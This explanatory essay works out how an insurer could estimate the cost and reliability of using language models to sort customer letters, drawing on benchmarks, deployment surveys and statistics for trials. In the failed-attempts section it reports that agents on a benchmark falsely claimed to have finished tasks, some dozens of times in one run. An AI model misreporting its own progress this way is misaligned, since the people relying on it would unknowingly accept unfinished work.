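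Whether the narrow model is worth building depends largely on the source of its labels. If it learns only from the general model's answers, it will probably copy most of that model's mistakes, and the insurer can reasonably expect, at best, equal accuracy and a break-even point eight years away. To do better, the insurer needs more accurate labels, which would have to come from the clerks' old records or their corrections to the general model's output.

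## Counting the work around the model

At about $3,200 a year, the general model would be one of the smallest items in the insurer's budget. Most of the money would go on deciding what the right output is, connecting the model to other software and dealing with its mistakes. *ACEM* (2026), a proposed method for costing software development by AI agents, gives an example of a task that costs $6.93, of which the model accounts for $0.38, or about 5.5%. The rest pays for about 13 minutes of a reviewer's time at $30 an hour. The figures are invented and leave out the cost of hosting and monitoring the system, but they illustrate how an estimate based only on a model's abilities could miss most of the effort.

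### Matching people on a benchmark

In the same 2020 discussion, Finnveden's critic argued that benchmark scores are a poor guide to how much work a model can take over. Google's T5 model had already roughly matched people on SuperGLUE, one of the test suites in Finnveden's exercise, but the critic saw no sign that it had transformed the economy.

One reason is that a human score partly reflects noise. Suppose that for 10% of the insurer's letters two queues are equally defensible, and clerks choose between them at random. If the insurer scores everyone against one clerk's choices, a second clerk gets 95%, by matching the 90% with a clear answer and half of the rest. A model that sorts the clear letters correctly and chooses at random for the others also gets 95%. So does a model that always picks the queue that would serve the customer better, because the first clerk's choices on the unclear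 letters were random. All three are at "human level", and more testing against the same labels would not separate them.

The critic therefore distinguished human-level performance from human equivalence, which would require a model to base its interpretation on the considerations that lead a person to prefer one. Test designers often pay people to label sentences without telling them what the labels are for. Employees can be more consistent than these labelers because they know the rules and what their decisions affect.

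### Rules that nobody has written down

The critic also argued that real tasks are underspecified. Even "recognise birds" leaves open whether to include cartoon birds, and whether the system should identify individual birds so that someone can count them. Language tasks raise many more such questions. Employees settle them by thinking about what the business is trying to achieve, what would be ethical and who will be accountable for the decision. A short instruction and a few examples convey little of this.

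At the insurer, a customer might write to thank the staff and add that the premium has become "a bit steep". The instruction to send complaints to the complaints queue doesn't settle whether this letter is a complaint. An experienced clerk may know that the regulator counts any expression of dissatisfaction as a complaint, or that the complaints team sends such letters back.

Finnveden replied that conventional software requires someone to know the exact procedure, whereas machine learning only requires someone to recognise the right result. He agreed, however, that specifying the task would still take work, and he didn't expect a description and ten examples to be enough to automate any job. His reply works for the letters on which clerks agree. For the rest, somebody with authority has to decide the right result, and the estimate should include the hours this takes, whichever model the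 insurer uses.

### Connecting the model to software and company rules

The critic thought that integration might be harder than the language problem. Other programs rely on a component's output having a fixed meaning, so a few wrong outputs can cause disproportionate trouble in later steps. In customer service, the model also has to find the right record, take the right action and follow company policy on what it may disclose. At each turn it is in effect writing a small program, and the number of possible programs grows exponentially with the number of functions it can use. Call-centre computer systems are often hard for even trained staff to use.

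The critic added that a company that cleaned up those systems enough for a model to use them might no longer need the model, since customers could use the same functions through a web page. If 150,000 of the insurer's letters are changes of address, an online form might replace most of them. Someone whose estimate starts from "automate the sorting of letters" can overlook this option.

Finnveden was more optimistic. He thought an error rate of 0.1% to 1% would be fine for many tasks, including much of the work of personal and research assistants. If a system orders something cheap every day with an error rate of 0.3%, it gets the order wrong about once a year. An assistant's employer can read the important emails before they go out. He expected integration to take less than a year of engineering once a system could handle most of the ambiguities of natural language. As a last resort, the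 model could use the same interfaces as people. He also doubted that accountability would drastically raise the required standard, because people had already automated a great deal with machines that could not be held accountable.

### What deployments have shown since

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports on AI agents that organisations had deployed. In it, 38% of practitioners named core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top development priority, while 17% named compliance and 3% governance. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), which summarises the same research, gives the sample as 306 practitioners and 20 case studies. Of the production agents, 70% used an off-the-shelf model with prompting instead of further training, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

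These answers support the critic's view on reliability and Finnveden's on accountability, though people who build agents may notice technical problems more than legal ones. They also show that most teams don't train a model, and that their work consists largely of limiting the damage the model can do. Some agents in the case studies write a bug report for an engineer and cannot change the live system. Others work in an isolated copy, where fixed rules check their changes before release. Many serve only the organisation's own staff, who can spot a mistake quickly and suffer less from it than a customer would.

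*Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) found similar caution at 12 companies. On an adoption scale from 0 to 5, seven companies had reached level 1 in production, four level 2 and one level 3. At level 2, companies gave agents bounded jobs, such as writing documentation or analysing logs, whose results people or tests could check before anything else depended on them. A company's level depended less on how capable its agents were than on whether it could limit what they saw and produced. This is close to what the critic predicted, although the sample was small and the work was mostly software development.

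The best evidence for Finnveden's view of integration is *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models* (2026). Data integration means combining databases that describe the same things differently, for example by matching a column called "surname" to one called "last name". A language model configured this process in about 1.9 hours per case, for roughly $9, while people needed an estimated 19 hours or more to produce results of comparable quality. The study covered only three cases, all standard, and none involved a live system with permissions and house rules. Even in these cases, most of the spending, $21 of $27, went on building data to check the results.

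Faster work in one place can also create work elsewhere. At a June 2026 event transcribed in Brookings' *AI and Economic Mobility* (2026), the MIT researcher Neil Thompson said that programmers often write code much faster with AI, but that the code can be harder for their colleagues to review. He thought the two effects had been roughly equal so far, which would explain why studies find weak productivity gains. He expected the balance to improve as firms redesign their work, and cited research on manufacturers whose efficiency fell after they adopted AI and later recovered.

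On this evidence, Finnveden was probably right that a standard connection to software takes well under a year, and perhaps too cautious, since language models can now do much of the connecting. The critic was closer to the truth about what would hold deployments back. None of these sources measures how long a whole company takes to get from first test to routine use, which is what matters most to the insurer, so the forecast of "less than a year" remains untested in that sense. Whether Finnveden's tolerance for errors is reasonable depends on how many steps a task has and how serious an error would be.

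### Errors in a chain of steps

Sorting a letter takes one step, while settling the claim inside it might take 20, including finding the policy, checking the cover, requesting documents and calculating the payment. If a system gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and one mistake spoils the result, it gets an *n*-step task right with probability *p*^*n*.

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
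|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 95% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |

An error rate of 1%, at the top of Finnveden's range, is therefore acceptable for ordering lunch, but if each of the 20 steps in a claim has that error rate, nearly one claim in five will have an error. To complete 95% of the claims correctly, the system would need an error rate of about 0.26% per step.

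Errors at different steps are seldom independent in practice. Suppose the system fails at every step on the 5% of claims that are illegible and makes no mistakes on the others. Its accuracy is 95% at each step, and it completes 95% of the claims instead of the 36% expected if errors were independent. If each of the 20 steps instead failed on a different 5% of the claims, it would complete none correctly. With 99% accuracy per step, the completion rate could be anywhere from 80% to 99%. Errors that cluster on the same difficult cases do less harm than the independence formula implies, and such clustering seems likely when the difficulty lies in the document. Because the same per-step accuracy can produce very different completion rates, the only way to know the rate is to measure it on complete claims.

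The formula also assumes that nobody corrects a mistake before it matters. If a check after each step catches four-fifths of the errors, and the system or a clerk then fixes them, an error rate of 5% per step falls to 1%, and success over 20 independent steps rises from 36% to 82%. Some errors are easy to catch because they produce an error message, such as a policy number that doesn't exist, but a valid number that belongs to another customer produces no message.

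This arithmetic gives teams a good reason to keep chains short. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, 68% of the systems ran for fewer than ten steps before a person intervened.

### The price of checking

If the general model misroutes 3% of the million letters the insurer receives each year, it makes 30,000 mistakes. At $10 each, they cost $300,000 a year, nearly a hundred times what the insurer pays to run the model.

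The insurer could have clerks check every letter. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), a cost model for computer security teams, gives a formula for the staff time this takes. As a fraction of the time needed to do the task by hand, it is

*Eη* + (1 − *E*)(1 + *β*).

*E* is the model's accuracy, and *η* is the time a person spends using the model and checking its answer, again as a fraction of the time the task takes by hand. When the answer is wrong, the person does the whole task by hand and also loses some extra time, *β*. The formula assumes that the person notices every wrong answer.

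To check a suggested queue, a clerk still has to read the letter. Suppose this takes 90 seconds instead of two minutes, so *η* is 0.75, and a wrong suggestion wastes the same 90 seconds, so *β* is 0.75 too. With an accuracy of 97%, the clerks need 78% of their present time, and the insurer saves $220,000 of its $1 million. Using a model to draft replies could save more, even if the model is less accurate. If reading a draft takes a fifth as long as writing one and 90% of the drafts are usable, the formula gives 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.3, a saving of 70%.

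At the Brookings event, Thompson described a real insurer that had found a task of this kind. It wanted a model to offer customers a payment based on photographs of their damaged cars, but matching its staff would have taken a huge amount of data. Instead, it had the model fill in a form, and a person corrected mistakes such as taking glare on a windscreen for damage. According to Thompson, this made the process eight to ten times as efficient. He was speaking from memory about a task with images, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much work this kind of checking can save on a language task.

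For sorting, it makes more sense to check only the letters with the lowest confidence scores, as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics does with its injury codes. Suppose the insurer sends the lowest-scoring 10% to clerks, and these letters contain two-thirds of the errors. The clerks cost $100,000 and prevent 20,000 mistakes, which saves $200,000. The table compares this policy with the others, assuming that the clerks make no mistakes.

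| Policy | Clerks' time | Remaining errors | Total, including $3,200 for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | $0 | $300,000 | $303,200 |
| Clerks sort the least certain 10%, with two-thirds of the errors | $100,000 | $100,000 | $203,200 |
| Clerks sort 10%, but the confidence scores are uninformative | $100,000 | $270,000 | $373,200 |
| Clerks check every letter | $780,000 | $0 | $783,200 |

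If the model's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, the 10% of letters it selects will be no worse than a random sample. They will contain 3,000 errors, so the insurer will spend $100,000 to save $30,000 and would do better not to check. This is a realistic danger, because in the tests of scientific prediction described earlier, the models' ratings of their own chances were a poor guide to their accuracy. Confidence can also be informative in general but useless for one kind of letter. A model that has never seen the rules for queue 17B may send every letter that belongs there to the ordinary queue for policy changes with complete confidence, and no confidence threshold will catch these errors. The same score may also correspond to a different accuracy in a new version of the model.

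The clerks' own errors matter too. Having a clerk sort a letter costs $1 and misrouting one costs $10, so a letter is worth sending to a clerk only if the model's chance of error is more than 10 percentage points higher than the clerk's. The doubtful letters meet this test if clerks are never wrong, since the model misroutes 20% of them. But these will often be the letters on which clerks disagree. If clerks misroute 10% of them, checking prevents only 10,000 mistakes, which saves $100,000, the same amount that the checking costs.

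Choosing which outputs people check can therefore change the total cost more than modestly improving the model would. *READY or Not* (2026) accounts for this in a method for testing agents, which starts with a reliability target for the people and the agent together, searches for the cheapest checking policy that meets it, and confirms the result on cases not used in the search. Two models with the same accuracy can get quite different results from this method, because one may give better warning of its mistakes.

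### The last mile

The cost of fitting a general system to one firm is often called the last mile. *The last mile problem in AI*, published by Brookings in 2024 and written by Thompson and two colleagues, uses this cost to explain why Svanberg and colleagues had found only 23% of visual work worth automating. About 80% of the tasks were technically feasible to automate, but customisation costs made automating most of them unprofitable.

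The share of work worth automating depends mostly on scale. By their estimate, a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work, and even a firm with more than a million could not profitably automate the last 15%. If vendors sold one system to a whole industry at competitive prices, the profitable share could rise to 88%, though this figure excludes the vendors' selling and administrative costs. Costs must fall exponentially for the profitable share to rise steadily.

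Thompson and his colleagues expected language models to have similar economics, which now seems only half right. The production survey suggests that most firms can skip the training that made custom vision systems expensive, but they still have to pay for specification, connections and checking. With selective checking, the insurer's system costs about 20 cents a letter, including the cost of errors, compared with $1 for a clerk. At a saving of 80 cents a letter, it takes about 125,000 letters to recover each $100,000 of set-up cost. The insurer receives that many in under seven weeks, but a small competitor with 20,000 letters a year would need more than six years. A vendor could spread the cost of connecting to common scanning software over many such firms, but it could spread much less of the cost of handling rules like those for queue 17B, which exist at only one company.

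### A project and its tasks

Adding up effort task by task can leave out work that belongs to no single task. Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* makes this argument using two software projects. Its author was one of three people who built Writely, which became Google Docs. The first version took about four months, or one person-year, and the three could keep the whole system in their heads and fix problems as they arose.

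The author later founded Scalyr, whose software took about 100 person-years to build. It ran on thousands of servers and had too many faults to fix one at a time, so engineers had to find single changes that removed whole categories of fault. When the largest customer left, the company spent months working out what its real advantage was, then years building on it. The author thinks the skills behind Writely would have been inadequate at Scalyr. An engineer who finishes a subtask also understands the rest of the system a little better, and may eventually rethink the whole design. A separate agent that forgets everything when its subtask ends can't do this.

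The essay, from late 2025, also estimates when the 50% time horizon would reach 100 person-years. METR's measurements then put the horizon at about two hours, and doubling every seven months would get it there around 2035. The horizon has since passed 16 hours. Starting from there, with the four-month doubling that the essay mentions as a faster possibility, the same calculation gives late 2030. But these calculations only extend the trend, and the essay's main point is that the trend may not carry over to projects that need different skills. A reader who researches language models objected that most research projects in that field take three or four months and are fairly easy to divide up. The essay's argument is probably strongest for work in which one year's decisions constrain what people can do the next.

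Running a post room is partly a project in this sense, though sorting a single letter isn't. A clerk may notice that 40 customers this week misread the same renewal notice, and tell someone to rewrite it. A model that processes each letter separately won't notice the pattern. The insurer should either budget for someone to look for such patterns or accept that it will miss them.

### Paying for failed attempts

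The cost of automating a task includes failed attempts, which people usually leave out when they price it. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li et al., 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours on each of 77 command-line tasks, such as repairing a faulty data analysis or reproducing a published experiment. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, completed 37 of them. Depending on the model, between 83% and 99% of the money spent went on tasks the model never solved.

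If a model succeeds with probability *p*, and a success costs *s* and a failure *f* on average, the cost per completed task is

*s* + *f*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $101 on tasks it solved and $664 on tasks it didn't. Including the cost of the 40 failures, each of the 37 successes cost about $820, close to the $838 that Li and colleagues report. Counting only the successful runs would underestimate the cost per completed task by a factor of eight.

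Failed runs cost more because they last longer and each step resends the whole history of the run to the model. Across all the models, the first hour used 18% of the money and produced 58% of the solutions, while the third hour used 51% and produced 21%. A one-hour limit would therefore have cut the cost per solution by more than two-thirds, but lost 42% of the solutions. GPT-6 Astra would have lost very few, since it found nearly all its solutions within an hour.

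The test makes failure look more expensive than it would be in ordinary use, because the designers chose hard tasks and the costs are estimates from list prices, without the discounts that developers offer for repeated text. The money spent on failed attempts also bought some partial progress, and a person might be able to finish some of that work. On 30 of the tasks, the models averaged 0.22 with all-or-nothing scoring but 0.65 with credit for partial progress.

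In another respect, an employer could get worse results than the benchmark. The test had an automatic grader that sent a model back to work whenever the model wrongly claimed to have finished. Runs that never passed produced 92% of all claims that a task was complete. Some models made the claim dozens of times in a single failed run, so the figure exaggerates how often a first claim is false. But an organisation without such a grader would have to pay someone to check the claims, or it would unknowingly accept unfinished work.

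A failed attempt at sorting a letter costs the insurer a third of a cent in model fees, so the insurer can ignore this cost for now. If it later has agents settle whole claims, the estimate will need a success rate, a limit on what an agent may spend before a person takes over, and the cost of that person's time.

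## Running a trial and stating the estimate

The insurer can measure a model's error rate for a few hundred dollars instead of guessing it. It splits the task into subtasks, compares each one with work that models already do well, tests a current model on real letters, and uses the result to estimate a range of costs.

### Splitting the task

Finnveden's test is to consider whether each subtask seems easier or harder than benchmark tasks that models have more or less solved. The insurer's answers might look like this.

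| Subtask | Similar task that models do well | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Read the page | Transcribing clear print | Similar for typed letters, harder for handwriting |
| Work out what the customer wants | Answering questions about a passage | Easier |
| Choose among the common queues | Sorting text by topic | Similar |
| Notice that a letter raises two matters | Listing the topics in a document | Harder, because the second matter may be half a sentence |
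| Apply the rules for queues 17B and 22 | Following written instructions | Harder until somebody writes the rules down |

To avoid being too optimistic, the insurer should also look for similar tasks that models fail. Finnveden suggested two further adjustments, though he had no formula for either. A subtask that differs a lot from ordinary internet text will probably need more fine-tuning. And if a published score comes from a model that saw 50 examples in its prompt, the forecaster has to judge how much training on 5,000 examples would improve that score.

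The test helps the insurer decide which letters to include in a trial, but it doesn't produce an error rate. Suppose queue 17B receives 5,000 letters a year, or 0.5% of the post. A random sample of 200 letters would contain one of them on average, and 37% of such samples would contain none. The insurer should therefore draw another 100 letters from that queue and report the result separately.

### What 200 letters can establish

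Suppose the insurer draws 200 letters at random from last year's post. Three clerks sort each letter independently, and a supervisor settles their disagreements. The clerks cost $600 at $1 a reading, and the general model costs 64 cents.

The model gets six letters wrong, or 3%. The usual formula for a 95% interval around an observed rate *p* in a sample of *n* is

*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

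which gives 0.6% to 5.4%. This formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of large samples roughly follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that it usually understates the uncertainty when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely if the model makes no mistakes, because the interval then has no width at all.

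Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. With *z* = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

If a trial finds six errors in 200 letters, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 1.4% to 6.4%. At $10 a mistake and a million letters a year, mistakes would cost about $140,000 to $640,000 a year.

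A trial with no errors still leaves some doubt about the true error rate. If that rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* letters is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Finding no errors in 300 letters therefore puts the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, so the model could still misroute up to 10,000 letters a year.

All these figures assume that the letters are independent of one another. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examines a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Questions about the same passage tend to be easy or hard together, and allowing for this made the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) three times as large. The sample was therefore only as informative as an independent one a ninth of its size. If the insurer took all 200 letters from the morning after a storm, they might be only as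 informative as about 22 independent ones, so it should draw them from the whole year.

### Comparing two models

It takes far more letters to find out which of two models is better. If each model reads its own sample, the number of letters per model is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a real difference of this size. The insurer needs about 3,800 letters per model to tell an error rate of 3% from one of 2%.

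The insurer needs fewer letters if both models read the same ones. Models tend to find the same items difficult, so an unusually hard batch affects both scores and has less effect on the difference between them. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the variance of the difference is close to *p*(1 − *p*), about half of what separate samples would give. By that rule of thumb, the insurer needs between 1,500 and 2,300 letters, depending on which model's error rate it uses for *p*. The clerks also have to label only one set.

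Averaging repeated runs can also make the estimate more precise, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between two typical models must be about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant if the analysis ignores the pairing. Wang estimates that pairing reduces this to 8 points, and that pairing with averages over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4. Another run costs the insurer a third of a cent per letter, while having three clerks read a new letter costs $3. However, a model that only has to name a queue probably varies less than one that writes a program. Repeated runs on the same letters also don't show how the model would do on different ones.

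The insurer should run the trial at the temperature it intends to use. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Miller advises against lowering it to steady the results, because that changes the behaviour under test.

Some differences are too small to be worth measuring. In the break-even calculation, a narrow model repaid its $25,000 cost within a year if its error rate was 0.22 percentage points lower than the general model's. Detecting that difference would take about 91,000 letters per model, or about 47,000 if both models read the same letters and Wang's rule holds. Even at $1 a label, the trial would cost more than the narrow model.

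The more candidates are compared, the more likely it is that one will look better by chance. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a public ranking of nine models on the knowledge benchmark MMLU and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not statistically significant after correction for the 36 possible pairwise comparisons. Suppose the insurer tests ten prompts, each on a different set of 200 letters, and all ten have a true error rate of 3%. About four times in five, the best-looking prompt will make three errors or fewer, an apparent error rate of 1.5% or less. The insurer should therefore test the winner again on new letters before quoting an error rate.

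The insurer can also check its procedure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so any difference must be noise. If the insurer ran one model twice with the same prompt and often found a significant difference, its analysis would be wrong. This check is worth an afternoon's work, because the same paper cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small.

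### Weak prompts and easy letters

A careful trial measures one model with one prompt, and the first prompt somebody writes seldom produces the model's best performance. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures improvements such as better prompting by estimating, for each technique, how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same gain on a benchmark. If a model with a new prompt matches one that took five times the compute to train, the prompt has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 5.

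Most of the surveyed techniques had gains above 5, and some above 20. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt had a gain of more than 26 on the SuperGLUE language tests, though less on other benchmarks. Asking a model to reason step by step had a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks, but each answer took about ten times as much compute. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used for the original training.

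These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had low confidence in their individual estimates. They also left out the cost of labor, which would be the insurer's main expense. Developers now build instruction-following and step-by-step reasoning into many of the models they sell, so customers probably have less left to gain.

A small change to the prompt can still improve the results. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level economics problems. Adding the sentence "Provide a complete explanation." raised average accuracy from 49% to 56%, while the cost per correct answer rose only from 2.8 to 3.1 cents. The sentence probably helped by making more of the models write out their working. With it, 93% of responses contained an explanation, compared with 58% without it.

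A poor result from an afternoon's work is therefore weak evidence that a task can't be automated. The insurer should set aside a fixed time, perhaps two weeks, to read the model's mistakes on one set of letters and add the missing rules to the prompt. Then it should measure the error rate on a fresh set, because the answers to the first set will have shaped the prompt.

Easy samples cause the opposite error. Suppose 60% of the insurer's letters are typed single pages, and the rest are longer or handwritten. If the model gets 1% of the first group wrong and 6% of the second, its overall error rate is 3%. A manager who tests it only on typed single pages will see a 1% error rate and expect 20,000 fewer mistakes a year than the model will make.

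People who prepare samples also tend to remove irrelevant text, which can be what makes an item hard. Akimitsu wrote a second version of each economics problem that included an irrelevant passage, typically about 37 words long. Accuracy fell by 12 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. Models that reason before answering lost about as much as those that don't. The insurer's customers often describe an illness or a holiday before they ask to change an address. The loss would probably be smaller for sorting letters, because it involves no long calculation that an irrelevant paragraph could disrupt, but the trial should still use letters exactly as they arrive.

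### Asking the model instead

A model's own prediction of how well it will do can be misleading, though it takes less effort to get than a trial result. In Akimitsu's experiment, the models on average rated the problems with irrelevant passages as easier than the clean ones, when they were actually harder.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this than older and smaller ones. Anthropic's Claude models, however, gave better estimates with each step up in ability.

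Only some of the models made better decisions after experiencing failure. In a second experiment, each model received nine offers of work in sequence, earning $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that the model could do half of them. A model that accepted every offer would break even, and one with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per offer. Several models, including the Claude Sonnet series, learned to decline more offers and made larger profits. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and earned roughly nothing. The models that improved still predicted success more than half the time, although they had a record of their earlier failures.

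The estimates were also unreliable on longer tasks. In a third experiment, models repaired real software over many steps and gave a new estimate after each one. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. The newest models in the study date from late 2025, and in the first two experiments none could reason before estimating, so current models may do better. The insurer would have to test them to find out, and it might as well use its letters.

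Success on a neighbouring task is also a poor substitute for a trial. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) had models predict one column of a table from the others, using 31 tables on subjects such as medicine and finance to create 316 tasks. For GPT-4o-mini, 81% of the variation in performance was between tasks from the same table, so its performance on one column gave little indication of its performance on another.

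Part of the reason is that some columns are hard for anyone to predict. When Ren and colleagues divided each score by that of a conventional statistical model trained on the answers, the share of variation within tables fell to 47%. The larger figure is still the relevant one for a manager who wants to know whether the model will work. For example, a model that sorts the insurer's letters well may be useless at predicting from the same letters which customers will cancel.

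The models' ratings of their own skill at a task were a comparatively unreliable guide in this study too. The pattern of a model's predictions on unlabelled cases was more informative, because models often failed by giving nearly the same answer every time. The insurer can run a similar check before it pays for any labels. Running the model on 10,000 unlabelled letters costs $32, and if it sends nearly all of them to three queues, something is wrong.

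Self-ratings are more useful for choosing which answers to check. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate themselves on several scales. Ratings of how much effort an answer had taken, or of the model's ability at the task, usually predicted mistakes better than ratings of confidence did. Effort ratings worked best on reasoning problems, and ability or confidence ratings worked best on recall questions. If the insurer wants a score to decide which letters clerks should see, it could ask the model for all three ratings and use whichever best predicts the errors in its trial.

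### When today's models fail outright

If current models still sort no better than chance after two weeks' work on the prompt, the trial gives no error rate to improve on, and the remaining question is when to try again. Erdil describes two ways to estimate this, either by extrapolating from what AI has done so far or by reasoning from the resources the task requires.

Erdil distrusts extrapolation for such tasks and gives an example. In 2012, the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human ability in the previous 20 years. Extrapolating from their answers put human-level AI a century or more away.

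Even a good series of data may not show which curve to extend. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) estimates that AI could do all the work people now do remotely once the industry's revenue reaches about $20 trillion a year, roughly what employers pay for that work. If Nvidia's revenue grew at a constant percentage rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. Since early 2023, however, it had grown by a roughly constant amount each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries. Erdil chose a path between the two and estimated about 20 years. Later data can rule out some curves. Fortune reported in August 2026 that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year, which fits constant percentage growth much better than constant quarterly increases.

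The other route starts from the human brain, which shows that certain resources are enough to do a task. Erdil lists these as about 10^15 operations per second while working, 10^24 operations of training, the data one person sees in a lifetime, and a learning algorithm that evolution found with fewer than 10^45 operations of search. He thinks that for most tasks developers already have everything but the algorithm.

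Erdil turns this into a probability by assuming that the search still needed could take anywhere from the number of operations developers had already used, perhaps 10^26 to 10^30, up to 10^45, with each power of ten equally likely. If the total number of operations used grows a thousandfold by 2030, developers will cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten, which gives a probability of about 20%. He halves this because the model itself may be wrong, then adds that other considerations could make the probability significantly higher.

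The result depends heavily on the upper limit, which is based on the most computing that evolution could physically have done. If evolution's useful search amounted to only 10^35 operations, the same method would give between 33% and 60% before halving. The calculation therefore supports the claim that human-level AI by 2030 is a real possibility better than it supports any particular percentage.

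For individual language tasks, the same kind of reasoning is more useful for predicting the order in which models will master them than the dates. Suppose models fail at two of the insurer's tasks, negotiating disputed claims and reconstructing a customer's history from 30 years of scanned notes. The insurer has few recordings of negotiations, and it may take two years to learn whether a settlement held. But it has millions of notes, and a program can check many of the reconstructed histories against the payments database. Models will probably master reconstruction first because it has more data and much faster feedback. Extrapolating from the current scores can't predict this order, since both scores are zero.

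Compute is less likely to be the obstacle for short tasks. By Erdil's figure, a clerk's brain performs about 1.2 × 10^17 operations in the two minutes it takes to sort a letter. A trillion-parameter model, which performs two operations per parameter per token, uses about 3 × 10^15 operations to process the same letter, a fortieth as many. Estimates of the brain's computing power are very rough, but a tenfold error wouldn't change the conclusion.

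The insurer should keep its 200 labelled letters and run each new model on them, which takes an hour and costs about 64 cents at current prices. It should also keep the letters private. If they appeared online, a future model might train on them, and its score would then be a poor guide to its performance on new letters. Once a model gets a fair share of the letters right, the insurer can start to extrapolate from the scores as it would from a benchmark trend.

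### Turning the result into a range

The insurer's error rate is only one of several uncertain figures in its estimate. The $10 it has assumed for each mistake is really a product of three others. Suppose a quarter of mistakes cause any trouble, each of those takes an hour to put right, and the hour costs $40 including compensation to the customer. The annual cost of mistakes is then

1,000,000 × 3% × 25% × 1 hour × $40 = $300,000.

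Before any measurement, each of these four factors might be three times too high or too low. The error rate, for example, could be anywhere from 1% to 9%. If all four were three times too low, the true cost would be 81 times the estimate, or about $24 million. But independent errors seldom all go in the same direction, so some usually cancel.

Multiplying factors is the same as adding their logarithms, and the spread of a sum of independent errors grows with the square root of their number. Four factors that are each uncertain threefold therefore give a product that is uncertain by a factor of

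3^√4 = 3² = 9.

If the threefold ranges are 95% ranges, the insurer can be 95% confident that mistakes will cost between $33,000 and $2.7 million a year. The clerks cost $1 million, so the insurer can't tell from that range whether the project is worthwhile.

When the factors have different uncertainties, the combined factor *U* follows from

(ln *U*)² = (ln *u*₁)² + (ln *u*₂)² + (ln *u*₃)² + …,

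where each *u* is the uncertainty of one factor. The insurer can use this to decide what to measure next. The trial with 200 letters reduces the uncertainty in the error rate from threefold to a little over twofold. Alternatively, the insurer could trace 100 letters that its clerks misrouted last year and add up what each one cost. This measures the other three factors together, perhaps to within a factor of 1.5. The table assumes that the central estimate stays at $300,000.

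| What the insurer has measured | Uncertainty factor | 95% range for the annual cost of mistakes | Chance that it exceeds $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | $33,000 to $2.7 million | 14% |
| Error rate, on 200 letters | 7.8 | $38,000 to $2.3 million | 13% |
| Error rate, exactly | 6.7 | $45,000 to $2.0 million | 11% |
| Cost of 100 past mistakes | 3.2 | $93,000 to $970,000 | 2% |
| Both the 200 letters and the 100 mistakes | 2.4 | $130,000 to $710,000 | Under 1% |

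Tracing old mistakes narrows the range far more than even a perfect test of the model would. The insurer could do it before choosing a model, and the result would apply to whichever model it chose. The insurer should still run the trial, because the true error rate might be 15%, well outside the range it first assumed.

A wide range also raises the average cost. Costs can exceed the central figure of $300,000 by far more than they can fall below it, so the average over all possibilities is about $560,000 before any measurement and about $330,000 after both measurements. A manager who budgets for the central figure will be short on average, and the shortfall grows with the uncertainty.

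The square-root rule does not hold if the errors share a cause. The letters that the model misroutes may also be the ones that are expensive to get wrong, such as a solicitor's letter with a deadline. The cost of clerks' past mistakes would then underestimate the cost of the model's, so the insurer should trace what would have happened to the letters the model misrouted in the trial.

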